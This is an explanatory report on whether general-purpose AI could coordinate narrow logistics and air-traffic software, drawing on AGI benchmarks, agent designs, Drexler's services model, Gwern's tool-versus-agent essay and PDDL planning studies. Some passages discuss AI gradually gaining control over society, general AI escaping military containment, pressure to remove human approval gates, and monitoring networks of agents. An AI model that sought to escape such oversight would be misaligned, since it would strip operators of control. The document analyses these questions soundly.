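# Could a General-Purpose AI Coordinate Narrow Systems in Military and Civilian Logistics?

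## General AI, narrow systems and the work of coordination

Logistics is the work of getting goods, people and equipment to the right place on time. Companies, armies and airlines do much of it with software, and most of that software is narrow. A narrow system is a program for one bounded job, such as forecasting how many boxes of a product a shop will sell next week, choosing the order of a truck's deliveries, or predicting whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. Such a program can do its job better than any person and still be useless for a slightly different one. For example, if a flood washes away a bridge and nobody updates the map, the routing program will keep sending trucks across it.

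People fill the gaps between narrow systems. A dispatcher, for example, reads the forecast, compares it with an email from the supplier, reruns the routes and phones the warehouse. The dispatcher is a coordinator, a person or program that divides work among narrow systems, passes results between them and resolves their conflicts. For decades only people could do this job, because it requires reading messy messages and dealing with surprises. Language models have made it conceivable that a program could do it. A language model is an AI that learns by predicting text, and today's models can also write code, read images and operate other software. Could a general-purpose AI of this kind coordinate narrow systems as the dispatcher does, and should it?

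The word "AI" alone is a poor guide to a system's weaknesses. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems called "military AI", from maintenance tools to drone swarms, and argues that a criticism of one type often fails to apply to another. Similarly, in a warehouse, a program that predicts when a forklift will break down has different weaknesses from a language model that reschedules the whole shift, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

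### What logistics and air traffic involve

Business logistics covers demand forecasting, purchasing, storage, packing, transport, customs and returns. Military logistics has the same core, but an enemy may attack the trucks or falsify the information. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines military logistics as the movement, supply and monitoring of personnel and equipment to sustain an operation. It divides this work into supporting deployments and tracking the performance and condition of people and equipment in real time. Supporting a deployment means acquiring material, planning the transport of people and equipment, and protecting the force.

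Grand-Clément lists logistics alongside command and control, information management, and training, but these categories overlap in practice. Her command category includes planning for lost equipment and developing courses of action, the military term for the options from which a commander chooses. A course of action is viable only if supply trucks can support it. A coordinator that connected supply systems to planning systems would be doing both logistics and command work.

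Air traffic management includes two distinct jobs, flow management and separation. Flow managers balance the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace, hours or days ahead. If thunderstorms will halve the number of landings an airport can accept, they hold flights at their departure airports or route them around the weather. Controllers handle separation, which means keeping aircraft a required minimum distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically for aircraft cruising under radar control. They do this by giving pilots instructions, with minutes or seconds to act.

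A mistake in flow management usually causes delay and wastes fuel, and there is often time to correct it, whereas a mistake in separation can cause a collision. The two jobs are connected, because a bad flow plan can send more aircraft into a block of airspace than its controller can safely handle. But a program's success at flow management is not evidence that it can keep aircraft safely apart.

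### What "general" means

A general AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can take on unfamiliar tasks in many fields, as a capable person can. Researchers roughly agree on this but differ on what a system must do to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, which are taken from a standard theory of human intelligence and weighted equally. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests, emphasizes learning and defines an AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

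Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used a looser standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), published in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He defined general AI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, and he called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. The standard leaves out the physical world and dealings with other people, but a dispatcher's work largely involves both.

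A coordinator needs human-like adaptability and perception, but not every human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, helps make both requirements more exact. It distinguishes perception (extracting and processing information from the senses), learning (gaining knowledge or skill through experience, study or instruction) and executive functions, which include planning and switching flexibly between approaches. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the framework's ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people manage.

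In logistics, adaptability first means coping with events that nobody modelled. If a strike shuts a port and the scheduling program has no field for strikes, someone has to work out which of the program's existing inputs the strike changes, or set it aside for the day.

Perception means forming one picture from evidence that comes in different forms and may be contradictory. For example, a coordinator might have a photograph of a crushed pallet, a driver's message that the load is fine, a stock table that has not changed since Tuesday and a forecast of snow.

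Coordination also involves learning new tasks quickly, such as handling a new customs form or the odd rules of one warehouse. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two abilities here that are easy to confuse. Adaptation is inferring an unstated rule from simple feedback about right and wrong answers, and long-term memory storage is keeping what recent experience has taught. A new employee who works out the warehouse's rules on Monday but has forgotten them by Thursday has adaptation but not long-term memory storage.

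### Where the leading models stand in December 2026

The leading models have rapidly become much better at adapting to unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In ARC Prize's results table, OpenAI's July 2026 entry scored 7.78%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

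Those scores depend heavily on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026: 62.7% in the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, with scores in the standard set-up of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Fable 5.2. What a coordinator retains between decisions may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The games also wait for the player's next move, whereas conditions at a port in a storm keep changing while the coordinator works out what to do.

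AI systems are much weaker at learning that accumulates over a long job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests them on realistic professional tasks, each with five levels. A system must pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in only 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and surrounding software, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, less than an employer would expect a new dispatcher to gain from correction.

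General models handle some of the visual tasks in logistics much better than others. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general models on 34 visual abilities. Astra matched people at reading text in images (98.1 against 98.0) and at reasoning about flat layouts (96.0 against 95.8), and it beat them at understanding documents and charts. It should therefore be able to handle shipping labels, invoices and floor plans. But at marking the position of particular objects in satellite images, Astra scored 26.4 and a specialist system scored 75.5. On questions about the content of satellite images, the best general model scored higher than the reference system. A general model may therefore describe a satellite image of a truck depot quite well but fail to locate a particular truck in it.

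Two studies tested counting, a skill warehouses need constantly, and got very different results. Rasheed and colleagues measured 82.7 for Astra against 94.0 for people. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that no model got more than 27.5% of their counting questions right, even with three tries at each, though Astra was again the best. The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Su and colleagues accepted a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly, and then removed those that the models already handled well. Their figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would miscount pallets on an ordinary day, but it does show that ordinary adults count correctly in many pictures that the best models get wrong three times in a row.

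Some of the remaining gaps are harder to measure. Mollick had Fable 5.2 write a research paper, with other AI programs as critics. The paper grew to 182 pages because Fable 5.2 added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. When he had it rebuild a famous literature course as a website, the first version was accurate but joyless. Fable 5.2 fixed such problems within minutes of being told about them, but it had not identified them itself.

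AI models already coordinate at scale, at least in software. The Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), described an experiment in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subordinate AI programs for eight days and produced a working operating system, starting from an empty folder. But the best score the article reported on a test of business workflows was 53.9%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. The difference may be partly because a model can quickly test whether an operating system starts, while many business tasks have no such quick check.

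### The tasks of coordination

Suppose a relief agency has to get 200 generators to a flooded coast by Friday. No narrow system can work from that goal directly, so the coordinator first has to divide it into jobs that the available systems can do, such as finding the generators, finding trucks, planning the routes and booking places to unload. It then assigns each job to a program or a person, which requires some knowledge of what each is good at and when it tends to go wrong.

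The coordinator also has to put the steps in order. It can't plan routes before finding out which depots hold the generators, but it can book drivers and look for unloading sites at the same time. Between steps, it has to convert units, because the stock system counts pallets, the truck planner uses kilograms and cubic metres, and the port books by the container. These conversions are tedious, and a mistake in one can ruin a plan even if each system's own calculations are correct.

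The systems then conflict, because the truck planner minimises cost by holding each truck until it is full, while meeting Friday's deadline requires sending half-empty trucks tonight. A solver, a conventional program that searches for the best or a valid answer to a precisely stated problem, can find the right balance only after someone has decided how much avoiding a day's delay is worth. That decision requires knowing what the generators are for.

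The last task is noticing that the plan has failed, and it may be the hardest to automate. Every system can report success while the operation goes wrong. For example, the trucks may leave on time and the routes may be clear, but the generators arrive without fuel. A plan checker is a program that tests whether a plan obeys the rules it has been given, so it would have passed this plan if none of those rules covered fuel.

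Software designers have standard ways of giving such tasks to a language model. The model only produces text. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the model uses another program by writing a request in an agreed format, which the surrounding software carries out. The software can then return the result to the model. An AI program that pursues a goal over many steps in this way, with limited human input, is called an agent.

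Weber describes several arrangements that cover different shares of the coordinator's work. In a router-worker design, a central model matches each request to one of a fixed set of jobs and passes it to the right specialist, so it does little more than assign work. In an orchestrator-worker design, the central model breaks up the goal, instructs the workers and may have another agent combine their results. In a planner-executor design, the workers also report back, and the planner revises the plan and delegates again until it has the desired result. Only this last design repairs a failing plan as part of its basic cycle, and it still needs a person or system to report the missing fuel.

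### Four grades of authority

An AI could do all of this work without having the power to move a single truck, because its power to act is separate from its capability. Wood and colleagues distinguish advisory, recommendatory and executory roles for military systems. Weber found a related divide between commercial products sold as "copilots", which ask the user to confirm each step, and the newer "agents", which plan and carry out many steps and show the user only the outcome. Governments and standards bodies have more formal schemes, but four plainly worded grades are enough to compare most systems. A storm that closes a road serves as the example.

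| Grade | What the AI does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Lists possible detours; a dispatcher picks one and enters it in the routing system | The trucks keep to the old route |
| Acts after approval | Prepares new orders for every driver, then waits for a dispatcher to accept them | The trucks keep to the old route |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces a detour and sends the orders ten minutes later | The trucks take the detour |
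| Acts alone | Sends the orders at once; the dispatcher can read about it afterwards | The trucks are already on the detour |

An approval gate is a point at which software must stop until a person accepts its proposal. If the gate is removed, a dispatcher who is too busy on the phone to respond is treated as having consented, whereas before, the software would have waited and the only effect would have been a delay.

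The AI's official grade can also differ from how it is used in practice. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A dispatcher who accepts every proposal within two seconds is in effect letting the AI act alone, even if the manual requires human approval.

A single system can also have different levels of human oversight for different decisions. Weber notes that some automated workflows stop for human inspection on every run, while others stop only when a decision is critical or the software's confidence falls below a set level. A warehouse might let an AI reorder packing tape by itself but require a manager's signature before it changes supplier.

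## The argument for a general coordinator and the argument against needing one

Some of the most direct arguments for general AI in military decisions come from people who sell AI. Charles Simon, chief executive of FutureAI, an early-stage company that develops AI algorithms, made the case in a 2022 op-ed for C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site. He expects a general AI to have common sense and background knowledge, to apply lessons from one field to another, and to generalise from limited or incomplete information. He predicts that commanders will consult it much as executives now consult spreadsheets, and will give its advice more weight as that advice succeeds. Some of its early advice would be poor, like a beginner's, but Simon thinks that with experience it would outperform people at decisions that require balancing a lot of information and predicting many variables at once.

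Simon was writing about strategy, but many logistics decisions fit that description, and his account of how trust grows may suit logistics better. A supply office makes thousands of deliveries, while an army fights few wars, so a coordinator would build up a record faster in logistics. But that record would come mostly from ordinary days, and what would justify buying a general system is its handling of disruptions, such as a strike that shuts the port. A thousand successful deliveries reveal little about how it would handle those.

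Simon also expects general AI to gain control over more and more of society, "not by force but because we listen to their advice and follow it". He thinks it highly unlikely that such machines would turn their weapons on their masters, but Zweibelson (2026) warns in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that conventional military frameworks cannot contain a general AI. Simon's main worry is that a hostile party will own general AI first, and he concludes that being first to develop it must be a top priority, a policy that would suit a company like his.

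Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) makes a more concrete case for a coordinator. It calls earlier military AI "narrow and brittle" because each system improved one workflow and could not handle the variety of data behind larger decisions. The company proposes teams of specialised agents, each with a model and tools suited to its job. A central coordinator would route tasks among them and restrict each agent to the access it needs. Some agents would combine flight schedules, ship movements, cyber operations and logistics into a single plan, then adjust the commander's options if the enemy did something unexpected.

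Scale AI's argument is strongest when it concerns tools the Pentagon already owns. The American military has hundreds of specialised simulation models, which only trained analysts can operate. A run can take days and the output is hard to interpret, so in a crisis planners often abandon rigorous modelling first. An agent could take a planner's question in plain English, set up the simulation, read the results and start a second run with different assumptions. The agent could do this without being a better strategist than a colonel, because it would only have to operate software that the colonel can't.

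Scale AI has a direct financial interest in this argument. It holds the prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system of this kind, and in its paper it urges the Pentagon and Congress to fund such prototypes at scale. But it also concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are immature and that plans which update themselves from live sensor data do not exist yet. It recommends testing planning staffs that use agents against staffs that don't, to find out what the agents add.

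### Ten aircraft and two fuel bases

An invented example shows what a coordinator can contribute. Ten aircraft need fuel. Base X is 2 hours away and base Y is 2.5 hours away, and each base can refuel one aircraft every 15 minutes. A narrow routing program that minimises flight time will send all ten to X. They arrive together after 2 hours, and refuelling them all takes another 2.5 hours, so the last aircraft is ready after 4.5 hours.

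The router has found the shortest flights, as its designers intended, but it has no data about the queue. The fuel-scheduling program at X can predict the queue but can't send flights elsewhere. A coordinator could pass the queue forecast to the router and request that some flights go elsewhere.

If *n* aircraft go to X, the last of them is ready after 2 + *n*/4 hours. The last of those at Y is ready after 2.5 + (10 − *n*)/4 hours. The two times are equal when *n* is 6, and any other split makes one base finish later. If six aircraft go to X and four to Y, all ten are ready after 3.5 hours, an hour sooner than before. This adds two flight hours in total, because four aircraft each fly half an hour longer.

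This is a good argument for coordination, but not yet for general AI. A programmer could put the flight times and refuelling rates into one larger solver, which would find the same split by trying all eleven possibilities. The solver would be faster and cheaper than a language model, and it would get the arithmetic right every time. Many apparent demonstrations of the need for an intelligent coordinator have the same weakness, because they show two unconnected programs that ordinary software could often connect.

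The case for generality begins with facts that the model doesn't contain. Suppose the foreign ministry of a country on the way to Y sends a letter withdrawing permission for military flights to cross its territory. The solver has no field for permissions, so someone has to read the letter, realise that it affects the route to Y, and work out that the detour raises the flight time from 2.5 hours to 4. The solver can then replan using the new flight time.

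| Aircraft sent to X and Y | Last aircraft ready, Y 2.5 hours away | Last aircraft ready, Y 4 hours away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 9 and 1 | 4.25 hours | 4.25 hours |
| 8 and 2 | 4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 6 and 4 | 3.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 and 5 | 3.75 hours | 5.25 hours |

With the detour, the best plan sends a single aircraft to Y. This still takes two extra flight hours but now saves only 15 minutes, so a commander might reasonably decide not to bother. Without the information in the letter, the solver would still choose the old 6/4 split, which is now worse than the crude router's plan.

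Once this has happened, a programmer can add a field for overflight permissions, and the solver will handle the problem alone next time. The value of a general coordinator depends on how often new kinds of problems arise and how much damage they do before anyone can update the software.

### Combining bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to get general ability without a general agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a route planner that returns a route and stops is a service. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a large enough collection of services, including services that develop new ones, could do anything a general AI could. He called this "comprehensive AI services", and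 in a talk at EA Global (2018) he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Drexler starts from the observation that buyers want specific results, such as a truck routed or a spacecraft designed, and no single job needs every ability at once. Specialists also learn in parallel and interfere with each other less. A chemical company employs chemists, engineers and accountants, and gains little by merging their daily work into one mind. Managing them is also a job, but Drexler points out that the manager's knowledge overlaps only slightly with theirs. On this view, coordination is one more service, and it needn't come from a system that can do everything.

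He supports this with a machine translation system from 2017. One component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which had specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. That component had learned to match fragments to experts and could do nothing else, so it was not a general intelligence.

Drexler suggests that the same approach could work for whole services. Software can describe every task and service with a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. It then matches a new task to the service with the closest numbers, and can search millions of entries in milliseconds. Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a floor. A task that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower service that uses more resources to adapt an old program or build a new one.

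To handle the foreign ministry's letter, such a system would need a service that reads official messages and returns changes to the solver's inputs. That would have been hard to build in 2019, but today's language models are well suited to it. A language model that turns the letter into a new flight time and then stops would be a service in Drexler's sense, even though its broad knowledge makes it useful. He says explicitly that a service can draw on very broad knowledge of the world.

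The two sides are closer than they seem. Drexler thinks we don't need a single system that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. His argument is compatible with using a very general model to coordinate a logistics network, provided that the model handles one bounded request at a time. The two sides still disagree about whether the coordinator should also be given the overall goal, such as keeping a relief operation supplied for three months, and decide for itself what to do next.

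Drexler's design has practical advantages. Engineers can test each part separately, get competing plans from independent programs and have another program look for faults in them. Scale AI's paper gives a modest example of the value of such testing. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tried software that spotted intruders on security cameras. It matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did much worse at dawn and dusk. The testers wrote operating instructions that recommended halving the guard force when the software was reliable and using a full force at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather. Because the testers knew when the software was unreliable, written instructions were enough to coordinate it with the guard roster.

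The weak point of the services approach is delay, because ten aircraft already in the air can't wait for a software team to build a missing service. The approach therefore works best where surprises develop slowly or resemble earlier ones. If new kinds of problems keep arising faster than developers can build services for them, a system that can improvise has an advantage.

Drexler doesn't claim his approach removes the danger. He expects that people will build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevents it, and he sees no clear line between a safe collection of services and an unsafe agent. Interacting services could also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, a possibility he says needs further study.

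### The pressure to let software act

Gwern Branwen makes nearly the opposite prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only supplies information and leaves people to decide whether to act on it, and "agent AI" to mean one that acts for itself. Gwern argues that buyers will come to prefer agents because agents get more done and because the freedom to act also makes them more intelligent.

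The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a human check takes half the total time, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so removing the person looks more attractive. Gwern gives high-frequency trading as the clearest case, since no firm there could stay profitable with many people approving trades.

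The same rule gives a different answer for the ten aircraft. Their operation takes 3.5 hours, nearly all of it flying and refuelling. Waiting five minutes for a dispatcher's approval would lengthen it by about 2%, a small delay for a chance to catch a serious mistake. The economic pressure would be stronger in an office where one dispatcher has to approve 400 changes a day, because the changes would queue for approval. The economic argument therefore depends on how long the human steps take relative to the physical ones, and logistics includes cases at both extremes.

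Gwern draws some evidence about the quality of human checks from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A dispatcher who overrides a good plan could likewise make it worse. But everything that matters in chess is on the board, while a logistics computer's data may lack the decisive fact, such as a foreign ministry's decision to close a route. Human judgement should keep its value for longer in that kind of work.

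Gwern's second argument is that an agent can ask for the information that would help most, while a tool works with the data it receives. If the letter about overflights is ambiguous, an agent could ask the embassy whether the ban covers aircraft already on their way. The essay also offers a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. The reason is that an agent can always choose to give advice and do nothing else.

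That proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and enough time to benefit from its experiments. A military airlift can't make huge numbers of mistakes with little harm, as a trading program or game player can, and its emergencies are rare and the hardest cases to learn from. The proof shows what an ideal agent could do, which may not be true of the real systems a buyer has to choose among.

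Gwern's argument is also about freedom to act, which is separate from generality. In one of the essay's examples, from the mathematics of queues, each arriving customer looks at two randomly chosen queues and joins the shorter one. The longest expected delay is dramatically lower than if each customer picked a single queue at random, and a third or fourth option adds little. The refuelling problem is similar, since most of the benefit comes from being able to use Y at all. But a very simple program can follow the rule "join the shorter queue", and it would be an agent in Gwern's sense while still being narrow.

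The essay is more convincing when it argues that the line between advice and action is unstable. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze only give directions, but so many drivers follow them that the directions change the traffic. If each driver gets the individually fastest route, those routes can fill up and everyone can end up slower, as the ten aircraft did at base X. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan will consider all of its owner's resources, including the tool itself, so the best plan may well be to let the tool carry it out.

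Events since then have partly supported Gwern's forecast. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, an advocacy site that warns about advanced AI, notes that the leading developers are making their systems more agentic because customers want it. A striking result is the operating system that Claude Fable 5.2 and its subordinate programs built. Building it also took a division of labour, which is the part of his forecast that Drexler got right.

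### General ability without a general machine

A third possibility is that general ability emerges without anyone building or buying a general coordinator. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that credits Drexler as a forerunner, calls this "patchwork AGI". It describes many agents with different skills and tools passing work to one another until the network can do things that no single agent can.

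Their example is a financial report. One agent receives the request and has a second find company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trend. The first agent then assembles the report.

Cost is the main force behind this. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies use cheaper specialists that are good enough. The software that sends each job to the right specialist then becomes the valuable product. Tomašev and colleagues also stress shared communication standards, which let agents from different companies find and use one another. The network will stay small if connecting a new agent takes months of work, but it could grow very quickly if connecting one takes minutes. A better coordinating program could then suddenly increase the network's abilities.

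People may be part of the patchwork too. A network that set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow tasks or physical work would still count, in a weaker sense. This is especially relevant to logistics, where software already assigns many drivers and warehouse workers their next task. Adding a few agents that choose the goals could change who is in charge while barely changing daily work.

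In the financial example, it is unclear where the generality comes from. The first agent has to understand what a good report contains, which specialists to call and whether their answers fit together. That may require most of the ability that the patchwork was supposed to make unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues allow for networks with no central coordinator, in which agents find or buy skills directly from one another. Even in such a network, some agent has to notice that a diplomatic letter matters to a fuel plan.

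Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because regulators can watch and restrict the messages between agents, while a large model's internal reasoning is opaque. They are less optimistic about assigning responsibility, since it is hard to establish who caused a bad decision when hundreds of agents each contributed a little, and there may be too much work for people to check. There might also be no clear moment when a patchwork of agents becomes generally capable. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems beyond any single member across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

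### Evidence that would divide the sides

A fair test would keep the narrow tools the same and change only the coordinator. Suppose an airlift office gave the same routing, fuel and weather programs and incoming messages to four coordinators. The first is a large solver that accepts only the inputs its designers planned for. The second follows Drexler's approach, using a language model that turns each message into changed inputs and then stops. The third is a general agent that keeps track of the overall goal and chooses which tools to use and which questions to ask. The fourth is an experienced human dispatcher.

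On days when every important fact has a field in the solver, the solver should do as well as any other system, and an agent that did worse would be adding errors. Days with surprises matter more. If the language model that only translates messages did as well as the general agent on those days, Drexler's position would look strong. If the agent did better, the office could give engineers a month to add the missing services and then repeat the test with new surprises. If the agent kept doing better each time, that would be good evidence for generality. Experiments with language models that direct conventional solvers already cover part of this comparison.

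Scale AI's proposed contest between planning staffs would show whether agents help, but not why. If the staff with agents won, any software that made the simulators easier to use might have done the same. Adding a third staff, with simulators connected by conventional software, would show whether the agents themselves made the difference.

The office could test Gwern's prediction by running the same agent with and without an approval gate and counting the minutes lost to waiting, the bad plans that dispatchers stopped and the good plans that they spoiled. Researchers could test the idea of patchwork AGI by replacing the coordinating agent with a much simpler program. If the network kept most of its abilities, its generality would lie in the collection of systems, but if it lost most of them, that would mean it had relied on a general coordinator.

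A cheaper study could use existing records. An airline or army could list a year's disruptions and check whether its software had an input for describing each one. The list would show how often a general coordinator could have contributed something the existing software could not. It should also record how much damage each disruption did, because one airspace closure that nobody had modelled could do more damage than a hundred routine delays.

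## Language models that direct planners and route solvers

Many research systems already use a language model to translate requests for a solver, much as Drexler's approach would suggest. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 60 studies of vehicle routing, the problem of deciding which vehicles serve which customers and in what order. In these studies, language models work as modelers, designers and coordinators. Modelers turn a description of the job into formulas or code, designers write search rules or propose routes themselves, and coordinators choose tools and pass results between them. A modeler leaves the search for good routes to the solver, which makes sense because the number of possible plans grows faster than exponentially with the number of customers, and solvers are built to search through them.

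### From a request to a checked plan

The standard formal language for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It describes a problem in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of objects, the facts that can be true of them and the possible actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The problem file lists the particular objects, the facts that are true at the start and the goal.

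*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a request into a structured summary of goals and constraints, then writes both PDDL files. A solver searches for a plan, and a plan checker looks for errors. The language model reads the error reports and chooses a program to make repairs, and the solver tries again, for up to four rounds. Finally, a language model puts the plan into ordinary words.

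Suppose a hospital's supply officer types, "Get the blood from the Southport depot to the Northport clinic, and bring the plane back to Southport." Truck A is at the depot, the plane is at Southport airport and truck B is at Northport airport. The towns are on different islands, so no truck can drive between them. An engineer has already written the domain file, which defines the actions load, unload, drive and fly.

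In its first draft of the problem file, the language model leaves out truck B. The solver reports that no plan exists, because nothing can carry the blood beyond Northport airport. The software sends this report back to the language model with the original request and the vehicle list, and the language model adds the truck. The solver then finds a plan with ten actions:

1. Load the blood onto truck A.
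2. Drive truck A to Southport airport.
3. Unload the blood.
4. Load the blood onto the plane.
5. Fly the plane to Northport.
6. Unload the blood.
7. Load the blood onto truck B.
8. Drive truck B to the clinic.
9. Unload the blood.
10. Fly the plane back to Southport.

The plan checker replays these actions from the starting facts. It checks that each action's conditions hold before allowing it, and that the goal is met at the end. If the plan lacked action 6, the checker would reject action 7, because the blood would still be on the plane. Once the plan passes, the language model writes instructions for two drivers and a pilot.

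Solvers and checkers reliably expose some translation mistakes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, inconsistent use of the domain's terms and incomplete starting facts, all of which can make a problem invalid or unsolvable.

A language model can also help when a problem is stated correctly but is too large for the solver to finish in time. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. In one, the language model used general knowledge to suggest promising actions. In the other, it used knowledge of the specific domain to predict a state that the plan would have to pass through, such as the blood being at Northport airport. Predicting such a state splits the problem into two smaller ones, and it worked better than suggesting actions.

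### Mistakes that pass every check

Now suppose the language model includes truck B but omits the plane's return from the goal. The solver finds the first nine actions, the plan checker accepts them and the language model describes them accurately. The plane then spends the night in Northport. The checker could not catch the omission because it compared the plan only with the problem file, not with what the officer meant.

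Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a finished domain file and a problem described in words. They accepted its translation only if the syntax was correct, the terms fitted the domain, the solver found a valid plan and a critic approved. The critic was the same language model with different instructions, so it may have missed the translator's errors. Accepted translations often differed from reference versions, even with the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Two formal problems can mean the same thing, so a difference isn't always a mistake. But matching the reference was especially hard in problems with times and quantities, and most real logistics problems have deadlines and fuel limits.

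*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) sets out a stricter test. It gives the planning system only a description in words and checks the plan against hidden formal rules, so a system that misreads a rule can fail even if its own version of the problem is consistent. This works in a laboratory, where someone has already written the correct formal version, but a supply officer has no such version to check a plan against.

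Mistranslation is fairly uncommon when goals are short. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording, which a better translator can't always fix because only the writer knows what they meant.

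*Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for airlift planning that asks the user a question when a request may have been misclassified. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, classifies each request as looking something up, changing the database or solving a planning problem. Another program converts the request and its classification into a list of numbers, so that requests of the same type end up close together. The closer a new request is to the centre of a known group, the higher the program's estimate that the classification is right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the interface asks a question, such as whether to minimise cost or time, before sending anything to the solver.

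Yang and colleagues used 400 labelled examples to teach the program to group requests and 200 more to calibrate its estimates. They then used the estimates to choose 100 examples for training the language model further. On 200 new requests, the finished system was 96% accurate, compared with 73% for GPT-4o mini without the extra training. It took 1.33 seconds per request, compared with 1.20.

The comparison may make the system look better than it is, because its accuracy figure counts only the requests it was confident enough to accept. A version that relied on the language model's own confidence still reached 92%, so the new confidence estimate contributed only a small part of the gain. The test was also much easier than the job, since a system can correctly recognise a request for a plan and still get the airbase or the deadline wrong.

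One of the study's examples shows how the system's confidence can mislead. A user wrote that a blocked route between two airports "needs to be shown". The system rewrote this as an instruction to mark the route unavailable in the database, and its confidence rose from 0.607 to 0.722. The user may have meant that, or may just have wanted to see the blockage on a map.

People can also catch such mistakes by inspecting the plan's structure. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that draws its plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and lines showing which results it needs. Users can edit a box directly, or select part of the graph and have the language model redo only that part. The supply officer might notice from such a graph that no box covers the plane's return flight. But the officer has to check the graph carefully, and automation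 bias makes that less likely after a hundred good plans.

### Choosing which program acts next

When a check fails, the language model in La Malfa and colleagues' loop picks from a set of repair agents. One corrects PDDL syntax, another looks for constraints missing from the files, and a third checks the timing of events. The language model can also write instructions for a new agent if the standard ones don't fit the problem.

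La Malfa and colleagues tested models on their own and inside the loop, with 50 problems of each type and three runs. These are the success rates on three types of problem involving the movement of goods:

| Problem type | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 in the loop | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
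| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

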